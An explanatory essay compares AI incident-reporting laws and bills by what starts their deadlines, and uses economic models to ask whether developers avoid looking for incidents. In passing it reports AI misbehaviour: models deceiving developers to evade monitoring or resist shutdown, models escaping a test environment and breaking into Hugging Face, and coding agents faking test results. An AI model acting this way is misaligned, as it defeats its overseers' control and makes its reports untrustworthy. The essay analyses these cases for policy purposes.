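# Awareness-triggered reporting deadlines and what AI developers choose to know

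## What starts the clock in AI incident-reporting laws

An incident-reporting law requires a company to tell a public authority, by a deadline, that something has gone seriously wrong. The event that starts the clock is called the trigger. Among the laws that cover AI developers, California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has its own rules, and members of the US Congress introduced two bills in the summer of 2026. All of these use an awareness-triggered deadline, which runs from when the developer learns of the incident, not from when it happens.

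These laws start the clock when a firm learns of an incident, because a firm cannot report what it does not know. If the clock started at the incident itself, a firm that took three weeks to find a well-hidden fault would miss a 15-day deadline before it had anything to report. Legislators still want early reports. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature found timely reporting "essential" for public authorities to learn promptly of ongoing and emerging risks.

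Starting the clock at awareness gives the firm considerable control over when it starts. Its managers decide how much to log, how many people read the alerts, when a suspicion becomes a conclusion, and who in the company may draw that conclusion. A developer that never finds an incident never starts the clock, so the rule may give it a reason not to look. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to acquire information because having it would bring duties or liability. It takes evidence to show whether AI developers do this, but how much room the laws give them to do it depends on the wording, which differs more than summaries of these laws suggest.

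### Knowledge, detection and notification

A firm has actual knowledge of an incident when someone whose knowledge counts as the firm's knows of it. An engineer who reads a log and sees that a model has copied itself to an outside server has actual knowledge. A firm has constructive knowledge when the law treats it as knowing of an incident because reasonable diligence would have revealed it. If nobody reads the same log for a month, the firm has no actual knowledge during that time, but under a constructive standard a court could treat the firm as having known from the day a diligent firm would have read the log.

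A company knows things only through people, so the law also needs a rule about whose knowledge counts. Imputed knowledge is knowledge held by an employee, contractor or affiliate that the law attributes to the company. Courts generally attribute to an employer what its employees learn while doing their jobs. Contractors and outside testers are harder cases, and AI developers use many of both.

New York, Illinois and one of the federal bills use a standard between actual and constructive knowledge. Their deadlines run from the firm "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The firm must actually have learned the facts, but the test is what a reasonable person would have concluded from them. A firm therefore cannot put off the deadline by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. It can still put it off by never gathering the facts, which a constructive-knowledge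 standard would prevent.

Detection time runs from the start of an incident to the firm's discovery of it, and notification time runs from that discovery to the firm's report. An awareness-triggered deadline limits only notification time, so a firm that takes a year to find an incident and two days to report it has complied with every law described here.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

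The term "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
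- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Outsiders may well notice the deaths and the damage, even if they do not know that a model contributed. But the deception may be visible only to the developer, and only if the developer is watching for it.

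*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes the penalty clause, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The clause applies to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under this clause. For a developer just above the revenue line, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

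The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, misstated the deadline in its synopsis, which said developers must report "within 15 days of the incident". Five pages later, its list of the bill's provisions correctly gave the period as 15 days from discovering the incident, as the statute does. A legislator who read only the synopsis would have thought the bill was much stricter, since a developer that took more than 15 days to detect an incident would already have missed the deadline. The analysis also notes that the bill's sponsors had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

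New York's deadline is shorter and its trigger is more elaborate. Section 1422 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours from "a determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, or 72 hours from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Its 24-hour rule for imminent danger matches California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) mentioned only the first 72-hour trigger, describing the period as running from "determining" that an incident occurred. If that were the only trigger, a company could delay the deadline by postponing the meeting at which it decides whether an incident occurred.

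The word "or" in the New York text leaves some doubt about when the 72 hours start. The natural reading is that they start at whichever event comes first. But a firm could argue that it only has to report within 72 hours of its determination, and that the reasonable-belief clause exists for firms that never make one. Although the text does not rule out that reading, a court would probably reject it because it would bring back the delay that the clause seems meant to prevent.

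Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) avoids this problem by removing the developer's determination as a trigger. The clock starts when the developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The deadline is again 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

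New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and like California's, they apply only to large frontier developers. Illinois has the same maximums, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the Illinois law in early July 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028. The section on incident reports has no later start date, so it should apply from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

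None of the three statutes defines "discover", "learn" or "determination", and none specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. They mention affiliates to add up revenue, not to attribute knowledge. Data-breach rules give more detail on what awareness means. Each state's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and, at least on the general form, whether it involved internal use of a model. None of the statutes requires the form to ask when the developer found out. An official reading the report can work out how old the incident is, but cannot tell from these items whether the report is late.

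### The European rules

The EU has two sets of reporting rules. One, Article 73 of the AI Act, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. The provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If someone dies, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days at most. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

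Article 73 is structured differently from the American texts. Its main duty is to report immediately once a link between the AI system and the incident looks likely, and the day count sets the latest permitted date. In some cases, a customer's awareness can also start the period, which none of the American texts expressly provides for.

The Act mostly leaves penalties for breaching Article 73 to the member states. Its list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover omits Article 73, but it covers providers whose quality-management systems lack a procedure for reporting serious incidents.

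Article 73's start date is the least certain of those given here. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to systems that those rules class as high-risk, so postponing the rules also delays Article 73 in practice, and the August 2026 date in older guides is unreliable.

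General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, fall under a different part of the Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A company could therefore know about a disaster and still have no deadline until somebody connects it with the model.

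The Code's safety chapter covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, among others. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies, so "without undue delay" is the only deadline that binds it directly. The Code carries no fines of its own, but the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches by providers of general-purpose models. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories had to comply from August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting in August 2026.

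### Two bills in Congress

Neither of the federal proposals is law. The broader one is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its deadline is 72 hours from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, the same wording as in Illinois. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident resembles the states', except that unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count whether or not anybody is hurt. Developers would therefore have many more incidents to report, and more reason to care when their awareness begins. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

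The other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is also in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its reporting deadline is seven days from when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, or sooner where harm is imminent. Besides accidents, developers would have to report attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, certain dangerous capabilities, and some near misses. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the bill covers. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day again counts as a separate offence.

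"Reasonably believes" may be a weaker trigger than the FRONTIER Act's "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", because on its face it requires the developer to hold the belief. A company with damning facts in its files, whose staff had concluded that nothing was wrong, would have met the FRONTIER Act's trigger but might not have met this one. However, this is the only one of the American texts that requires a report to give the date, or approximate period, when the developer discovered the information, which makes it much easier to check whether the report was late.

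The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text of the AI Incident Reporting Act dates from a month earlier. No AI bill out of committee had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 13 November, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) was treating federal AI legislation as a task for the next Congress that might face a presidential veto. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

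Federal reporting rules still matter to the states because all three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated, if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal 72-hour rule could plausibly qualify in all three states. A seven-day rule is stricter than California's 15 days but looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

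| Law or bill | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation (large developers only) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination, or facts establishing a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (large developers only) | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 |
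| Illinois SB 315 | Facts establishing a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Likely causal link (report at once); awareness of the incident (outer limit) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Mostly set by member states | Original start 2 August 2026; Commission proposed delay to December 2027 or August 2028 |
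| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Under the Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies to signatories since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Facts establishing a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation per day | House bill, not enacted |
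| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer knows or reasonably believes | 7 days; faster if harm is imminent | $2 million per violation per day | House bill, not enacted |

### One incident under each rule

Suppose all seven rules are in force and cover a large developer's frontier model. On day 0, the developer loses control of the model and a person dies as a result. The danger then passes, so the 24-hour rules do not apply. On day 20, an automated monitor flags unusual activity. On day 25, an analyst looks into the alert and reasonably believes that the model caused the death. On day 40, an internal investigation confirms it. On day 55, the company's lawyers conclude that the law requires the company to report the event.

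The middle columns below show the day the report would be due if each stage started the clock. The last column gives the date that best fits the wording.

| Rule | Alert (day 20) | Analyst's belief (day 25) | Confirmation (day 40) | Lawyers' finding (day 55) | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 35 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 40 or 55; wording leaves it open |
| New York | 23 | 28 | 43 | 58 | 28 |
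| Illinois | 23 | 28 | 43 | 58 | 28 |
| EU Article 73 (death) | 30 | 35 | 50 | 65 | At once on suspicion, about day 25; 35 at the latest |
| EU Code (death) | 30 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 | 28 | 43 | 58 | 28 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 27 | 32 | 47 | 62 | 32, if the analyst's belief counts as the developer's |

California has the widest spread of possible start dates. "Discovering" an incident could mean coming to believe on reasonable grounds that it happened or establishing that it did, and the statute does not specify which. The lawyers' date, day 55, is the hardest to defend, because all the company learns that day is how the law classifies the incident. The statute lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, which favours the earlier date because it suggests that the drafters did not expect firms to wait for a finished investigation. Under the rule in the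 committee's synopsis, the report would have been due on day 15, five days before anyone at the company had any sign of trouble.

The reasonable-belief laws give a firmer answer, but day 28 is still not certain. If the alert on day 20 was specific enough, the facts behind it may already have been sufficient, in which case the report was due on day 23. None of these texts addresses whether a firm "learns" what its software has flagged but no employee has read. This question will come up often, because developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The deadline may also depend on who employs the analyst. If the analyst works for the developer, the analyst's belief is very likely the developer's too. If the analyst works for an outside testing firm and has not yet passed the finding on, the 72 hours may not have begun.

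If the company files a single report with every authority on day 58, three days after the lawyers finish, the report is 30 days late in Illinois. In California it is 18 days late, three days late or 12 days early, depending on what "discovering" means. The daily penalties in the federal bills make such disputes expensive. A 30-day delay could cost up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the maximum would be $52 million if the developer's belief dates from day 25 and $22 million if it dates from day 40.

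The company's apparent performance also depends on which event counts as discovery. If it is the analyst's belief, detection took 25 days and notification 33; if it is confirmation, detection took 40 days and notification 18. The authorities hear of the death on day 58 either way, so a firm or a regulator can appear to have cut notification time just by dating discovery later.

Without the monitor, the first date in the sequence never occurs, and neither do the dates that depend on it. If a journalist then calls the company with convincing evidence on day 200, the company can report on day 203 and still meet the deadline in New York and Illinois. In California, it has until day 215.

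## The view that reporting deadlines discourage firms from looking

The case against awareness-triggered deadlines is that a developer that wants to save money will look less hard for incidents than it would if there were no reporting law. Monitoring costs money and may uncover incidents that the developer must then report within days. A developer that doesn't monitor avoids that expense and still meets the deadline, because the deadline starts only when it becomes aware of an incident. The authorities would then get fewer and later reports than legislators expected.

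Firms can avoid looking for problems without planning a cover-up, because a manager can give an ordinary reason for turning down a second monitoring tool or deleting logs after a week. Two economic models, one about dangerous products and one about pollution, explain why a firm might gain from such decisions. Neither model includes a deadline, so they also help show how much of this avoidance would remain without one.

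### A duty to disclose makes knowledge less valuable

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms whose products may injure buyers. At first a firm knows only how likely each level of harm is across products in general. It can pay a cost, *k*, to test its own product and learn *h*, the harm to expect from it. This cost varies between firms. Customers also know the general odds, but they cannot observe *h* or tell whether a particular firm has tested.

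Under a mandatory rule, a firm that learns *h* must disclose it. Knowing *h* is still worth something to the firm, because it can set a better price once everyone knows how dangerous the product is. The value of testing is E(π(*h*)) − π(E(*h*)), where π is the firm's profit and E is an average over all levels of harm. The first term is the firm's average profit when it discloses its true harm, and the second is its profit when customers assume average harm. The firm tests if the difference is at least *k*.

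Testing is worth more to a firm under a voluntary disclosure rule than under a mandatory one, for two reasons. A firm that tests can publish good results and suppress bad ones, which raises its expected profit. A firm that does not test earns less, because customers know that some silent firms are hiding bad results and so expect more harm than average from all of them, though not the worst, since a silent firm may not have tested. A mandatory rule removes both incentives. Firms that test must disclose bad results too, and customers take silence to mean that a firm has not tested, so they expect only average harm from it.

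Two of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples show that either rule can be better for society. In both, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the other 10% at 7, production costs nothing, and the harm is either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the other half. The examples differ only in how common the higher harm is.

| | Harm usually low (80% chance of 4) | Harm usually high (75% chance of 6) |
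|---|---|---|
| Value of testing, mandatory rule | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of testing, voluntary rule | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test, mandatory rule | Those with a cost of 0.2 | None |
| Firms that test, voluntary rule | Those with a cost of 0.2 | Those with a cost of 0.2 |
| Social welfare, mandatory rule | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Social welfare, voluntary rule | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When the harm is usually high, it averages 5.5, so a firm that has not tested can sell only to customers who value the product at 7. It charges them 1.5 and earns 0.15 per potential customer. If it must disclose, testing raises its expected profit to 0.325. That gain of 0.175 is less than the price of the cheapest test, so no firm tests, and nobody learns which products are safer. If firms may keep quiet, testing is worth 0.218, half of them test, and customers hear about the products with a harm of 4. More people then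 buy those products, and the benefit outweighs the cost of the tests.

When the harm is usually low, the same firms test under both rules, so the right to keep quiet only lets them hide bad results. Customers who value the product at 5 then buy some products with a harm of 6.

Polinsky and Shavell did not find a simple condition that separates the two cases. But the voluntary rule can be better only if a duty to disclose would stop some firms from testing. For an AI developer, this means there must be monitoring that it would pay for if it could keep the results private, but not if it had to report them. The voluntary rule also has no advantage if firms already pay for all the harm they cause, because the two rules are equivalent under strict liability (where a firm pays however careful it was).

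### Looking makes a firm easier to catch

In that model, bad news costs a firm sales. In practice, firms that investigate themselves worry more about fines and lawsuits, and Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) modelled this worry in *Environmental Self-Auditing*. The firm in their model does not know how much harm its operations cause, or why, and must investigate before it can fix a fault. Investigating costs *i* and reveals both the amount of harm and its cause. The firm can then fix the fault at a cost *c*, which removes the harm *h*, or leave it alone. A regulator may find the harm and fine the firm, and is more likely to find it after an investigation, because inspectors can read the documents the investigation produced and employees can report what they learned from it.

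Society is better off when the firm fixes any fault that costs less to fix than the harm it does. The regulator can achieve this by setting the fine so that the expected fine for a firm that has investigated equals the harm. If the harm is 100 and the regulator catches 80% of firms that have investigated and left the fault unfixed, the right fine is 125. A firm that knows about the fault then expects to pay 100 for leaving it, so it fixes the fault whenever the repair costs less than 100.

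The same fine gives the firm too little reason to investigate in the first place. Let *F* be the fine, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that the regulator finds the harm with and without an investigation. Society gains from an investigation if

- *i* is less than the expected value of (*h* − *c*), counting only faults worth fixing.

The firm gains from one only if

- *i*, plus the expected value of (*p* − *q*)*F* for faults not worth fixing, is less than the expected value of (*qF* − *c*) for faults worth fixing.

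These conditions differ in two ways. First, looking raises the fine the firm can expect for faults that it finds and sensibly leaves unrepaired. This is a cost to the firm but not to society, because a fine only moves money from the firm to the state. Second, the firm undervalues the repairs that are worth making. Society gains the whole harm, *h*, that a repair prevents, whereas the firm saves only *qF*, the fine it could have expected if it had stayed ignorant. Because *q* is smaller than *p*, *qF* is less than *h*.

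Suppose the harm is 100, investigating costs 10, and the fault is equally likely to cost 40 or 150 to fix. The regulator finds the harm 80% of the time if the firm has investigated and 20% of the time if it has not. The fine is 125. If the firm doesn't investigate, society bears the full harm of 100. If it does, it fixes the fault when the repair costs 40 and leaves it when the repair costs 150, so repairs and remaining harm average 70. The investigation therefore saves society 30 and costs 10.

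If the firm investigates, it pays 10 for the investigation and, on average, 20 for repairs and 50 in fines, for a total of 80. If it does not investigate, it expects to pay 20% of 125, which is 25. Investigating therefore costs the firm 55 more. The investigation accounts for 10 of that, and the extra expected fine for the expensive fault accounts for 37.5. The remaining 7.5 comes from the cheap fault, which the firm spends 40 to fix if it investigates, compared with an expected cost of 25 if it does not. The firm would refuse to investigate even if somebody else paid for the investigation.

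Changing the details does not easily solve the problem:

| Version of the example | Firm's expected cost if it looks | If it does not look |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 25 |
| Fines only for faults worth fixing | 30 | 12.5 |
| Every fault costs 40 to fix | 50 | 25 |
| Fine of 500 | 105 | 100 |

A negligence rule, which fines firms only for faults they should have fixed, removes the fine for the expensive fault, but the firm still undervalues the cheap repair and does not look. Making every fault cheap to fix does not help either. With a fine of 500, a firm that does not look expects to pay 100, which is exactly the harm. A firm that looks faces an expected fine of 400 for any fault it leaves, so it will spend 150 to prevent a harm of 100. Looking would bring its costs to 105, more than the 100 it expects to pay otherwise, so it prefers not to look. With a fine above 525 it does look,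 but society then spends 105 to deal with a harm of 100 and would have been better off if the firm had done nothing.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to set different fines for firms that investigated and firms that did not, which requires a regulator to know which are which. Laube and Böhme (2016) modelled laws that oblige firms to report security breaches to an authority, which can audit firms and punish those that failed to report. The audits cannot distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it, yet under an awareness-triggered deadline only the first has broken the law. Even on optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses, Laube and Böhme concluded that it may be difficult to find a level of punishment at which the law benefits society.

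The firm's gain from ignorance depends heavily on the example's assumption that outsiders have a 20% chance of finding the harm. If they would probably find it anyway, the firm gains much less by staying ignorant.

### The Coors audit

Supporters of legal protection for firms that investigate themselves often cite the Coors Brewing Company. In the early 1990s Coors audited its brewing operations in Golden, Colorado. The audit took 18 months and cost $1.5 million, according to Reason's *Tastes Great! More Polluting!*, and found that brewing released about 17 times as much of a class of air pollutants as the government had assumed. Much of the pollution came from spilled beer, which gave off ethanol. No major American brewer had a permit that addressed these emissions. Coors reported the findings to the state health department, which sought to fine it more than $1 million.

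The two sides settled in early 1994. *Colorado's Environmental Audit Privilege Statute* (Creighton, 1996) reports that Coors agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty, plus the $137,000 that the state calculated it had saved by not preventing the pollution. Colorado's attorney general, Gale Norton, later said that under the law at the time "ignorance was rewarded".

Coors would probably have escaped a fine if it had not looked. Westword's *Pollution Absolution*, a newspaper report from the time, describes a backlog at the health department. Cynthia Goldman, a lawyer who was married to a Coors spokesman and wrote a bill to protect companies like Coors, told the paper that the department could not possibly find every polluter that kept quiet. In the terms of Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, the audit and the disclosure together raised the chance of a fine from almost nothing to near certainty.

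The case shows that looking can be costly, but Coors did look, so it is not an example of a firm deciding not to. The $100,000 penalty was a fifteenth of what Coors had spent on the audit. Coors also paid the $137,000 it had saved by polluting, which a brewer that never investigated would have kept. The state maintained that Coors had a legal duty to report what it found, which Coors denied. The fine was for the emissions, not for a late report, so the case is evidence about liability but weak evidence about deadlines.

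Survey answers give a rough idea of how other companies reacted to this risk. Reason cites a Price Waterhouse survey in which more than 45% of companies with environmental audit programmes did not want to expand them, because the information could be used against them. The Independence Institute's *Environmental Audits*, a paper from a think tank that favoured legal protection for audits, gives fuller figures, apparently from the same survey. About 75% of industrial companies had some form of audit programme, and 10% of those said that the government had used an audit report against them. Most companies were therefore auditing, and the fear affected how extensively they did it. They also had a motive to overstate the fear, because industry was lobbying for protection at the time.

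AI developers have similar worries. According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of cases in which AI has caused harm, product-liability suits against OpenAI are growing in number, and a company that describes its failures honestly and in detail may be giving evidence to the people suing it. The companies best placed to understand AI failures are therefore also the most reluctant to document them, according to the commentary. That reluctance would exist even without a reporting law.

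### What the deadline adds

Extending the earlier example helps to separate the effects of liability, the duty to report and the deadline. With liability alone, looking costs the firm 55 more than not looking. If firms must also report whatever they find, with no time limit, and they obey, the regulator learns of every fault that an investigation uncovers. The chance of a fine for an unrepaired fault then rises from 80% to 100%. If the fine stays at 125, looking costs the firm 92.5, which is 67.5 more than not looking. Liability accounts for 55 of this difference and the duty to report for 12.5.

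A deadline would add nothing to these figures, because in the model an investigation gives a complete answer at once. Real investigations usually begin with a sign that may mean nothing. Farran and Adams (1991), in *Environmental Regulatory Objective*, described the difficulty for leaks and discharges from factories. To find out whether a discharge was reportable, a company might need to analyse laboratory data, estimate flow rates and compare the results with its permits, and the work often involved several people and took time. If companies simply reported nearly every operating incident, Farran and Adams warned, they would flood the emergency system with false alarms. (Farran was a chemical company's lawyer, and Adams had been in charge of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

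Early signs of an AI incident can be harder to interpret than a laboratory result. A coding agent that keeps trying a forbidden command may have a bug, may be following a badly written instruction, or may be trying to get around its controls. A weak alert does not start the deadline under the 72-hour laws, but a developer that is still investigating cannot know at what point a court will later decide it had enough facts for a reasonable belief. It can rush the investigation, file a report that may turn out to be wrong, or keep investigating and risk a penalty for reporting late. It can also avoid this choice by setting its monitor to raise fewer alerts.

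Liability and the duty to report are costly mainly when there is a real incident, but a short deadline makes false alarms expensive too. Suppose a monitor raises 50 serious alerts a year, one of which is a reportable incident, and resolving an alert within 72 hours costs $20,000 more than resolving it at a normal pace. The deadline then costs the developer $1 million a year, as much as New York's maximum fine for a first violation, even if it never files a late report. A less sensitive monitor that raised five alerts a year would reduce the cost to $100,000, but it would probably miss some incidents and catch others later. So a short deadline in particular discourages firms from collecting faint, early signals, which are the most useful for stopping an incident before it gets worse.

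If this is right, the effect should be smaller under California's 15-day limit than under a 72-hour limit, since 15 days is long enough to investigate many alerts properly. A developer subject to both must still meet the shorter one.

Simple paperwork should reduce the effect as well. Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest more relaxed timelines for many incidents in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Where a fast report would interfere with containing the damage, they would require only a simple notice at first and a thorough report later. The state laws are already fairly close to this because they require only a short report. A developer that reports early has little to write but still creates a dated record of what it suspected, and officials or plaintiffs may ask what it did next.

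### Duties that depend on a risk assessment

Arnold and Llerena also describe a more direct reason not to look. If a company has to report only what comes up in a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. Arnold and Llerena were writing in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They wanted the law to give governments more information about models that companies use internally but have not released.

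A firm can more easily avoid learning what a risk assessment would find than avoid learning of an incident. An engineer can come across an incident by accident, or a victim can call the firm, but a risk assessment has to be planned, and a manager can prevent it by leaving it off the schedule.

The states count a model's deception of its developer only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which raises a similar problem. Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in met this condition. They point out that often nobody can tell whether an incident indicates greater risk to the public without more information, which reports are supposed to produce. A developer that knows its model deceived it, but never studies what the deception implies about catastrophic risk, could argue that it has not learned the facts that trigger the deadline.

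The argument is not an objection to reporting duties in general. Arnold and Llerena believe that mandatory reporting on unreleased models can reduce such incentives if the law also sets minimum requirements. They are also sympathetic to periodic reports, and cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which holds that these reports avoid an incentive to rush assessments before a release. Periodic reports also have no awareness trigger, because they fall due on set dates whether or not the company has found anything.

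### Where the models fit AI developers badly

Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that the regulator can set the fine as high as it needs to, and that the fine is for the harm. The state AI laws instead punish a failure to report, and their capped penalties are small compared with a large developer's revenue. A developer that fears what it may find is more likely to fear lawsuits and lost customers than these penalties. Reporting laws can make both more likely, but developers would face these risks even without the deadlines.

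The model assumes that a repair removes the harm, which makes it too optimistic about AI incidents. Most incidents that the state laws cover have already hurt somebody by the time the developer could find them. In the example, an irreversible harm works like a fault that is too expensive to fix, so the firm expects to pay 110 if it looks and 25 if it does not. Looking still benefits society, since it may prevent the next incident, but much of that benefit goes to other companies and the public.

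In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the people at risk are the firm's own customers, who pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. But an AI incident may injure people who have never used the model, and the report goes to a state agency, so sales may hardly change. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that each firm makes a different product, so one firm's news does not affect the others. But AI developers build similar systems and watch each other closely. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) modelled a laboratory whose warning about a dangerous capability also reveals to a rival how far its research has got. The rival may then make its next investment sooner, so more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often. Ding's laboratories are free to keep quiet. If the law required them to report and the reports were not kept confidential, those that obeyed could avoid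 helping their rivals only by not finding the evidence.

Both models also assume that a firm risks being caught if it lies about what it knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the authorities can sometimes find out whether a firm had the information, by issuing subpoenas and questioning people under oath. If concealment were safe, a dishonest developer would do better to look, fix what it wanted to fix and report nothing. Strategic ignorance appeals to a company that wants fewer legal obligations but intends to obey the law, or expects to be caught if it doesn't.

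Each model also simplifies by assuming that the firm decides once, as a single actor, whether to look. AI developers monitor their systems continuously, for many purposes, and the people who decide how closely to watch are not always the people who would suffer from a bad discovery. Individuals can have their own reasons to stay uninformed. Farran and Adams report a warning from Richard Stewart, then the head of the US Justice Department's environment division, that corporate officers might avoid learning about violations so that prosecutors could not charge them with "knowing" ones. The state AI laws place the duty to report on the company, so a junior engineer has less reason to worry about this, but an executive may still prefer not to be told about problems.

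Economic theory is divided on whether reporting rules reduce detection. In an earlier model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme let firms divide their security spending between preventing breaches and detecting them. Firms that had to share information about breaches with an authority spent too much on detection and too little on prevention. Depending on how the authority enforced the rule, they might also shift spending from detection to prevention. An AI developer that makes this second shift may be making a sensible choice, but an outsider who sees only that it files few reports cannot tell whether it has had few incidents or has missed them.

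Pfaff and Sanchirico's result depends most on the assumption that a firm, left to itself, does not care about the harm it causes. That is a reasonable description of a brewery whose fumes drift over the neighbours, but a poor one of a developer whose model is running out of control on the developer's own computers, or whose most valuable software has been stolen.

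## The view that firms have enough reason to look anyway

A developer that loses control of a model may lose its own data, computing time and trade secrets, so it has reasons apart from reporting laws to look for incidents. Outsiders may also find an incident first. Filing a short report with a state agency is a small burden compared with a stolen model or a lawsuit over a death. On this view, a deadline that starts at awareness does little harm, because firms will look for incidents anyway.

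Part of this view appears in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary by the think tank IAPS of a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto. Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to help developers manage their own risks as well as inform governments. But they also expect developers to withhold information that could hurt their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. To address this, they propose anonymous reports and safe harbours, which limit how a firm's reports can be used against it, so they evidently do not think self-interest is enough.

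### Losses that fall on the developer

Suppose that, in the running example based on the model by Pfaff and Sanchirico, the firm bears 80 of the harm of 100. The regulator then needs a fine of only 25 to make a firm that has investigated expect to pay for the other 20. Looking still costs the firm 80 on average, while not looking costs it 85, which is the 80 it suffers plus a 20% chance of the fine. The firm therefore looks, but it would not if its share of the harm were below about 73.

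The developer's share of the harm varies greatly between incidents. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer loses an asset that cost a great deal to produce, but if a model helps somebody poison a water supply, other people bear nearly all of the harm. The state laws leave out thefts that injure nobody, so a developer would not have to report some of the incidents it has the strongest reason to look for.

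Monitoring also improves the product. Customers will not keep paying for a coding agent that fakes its test results, and the logs that expose this may also expose more serious deception. A developer that stopped keeping logs to avoid reportable incidents would have trouble fixing ordinary faults. But it could keep the logs and search them only for the faults that customers complain about.

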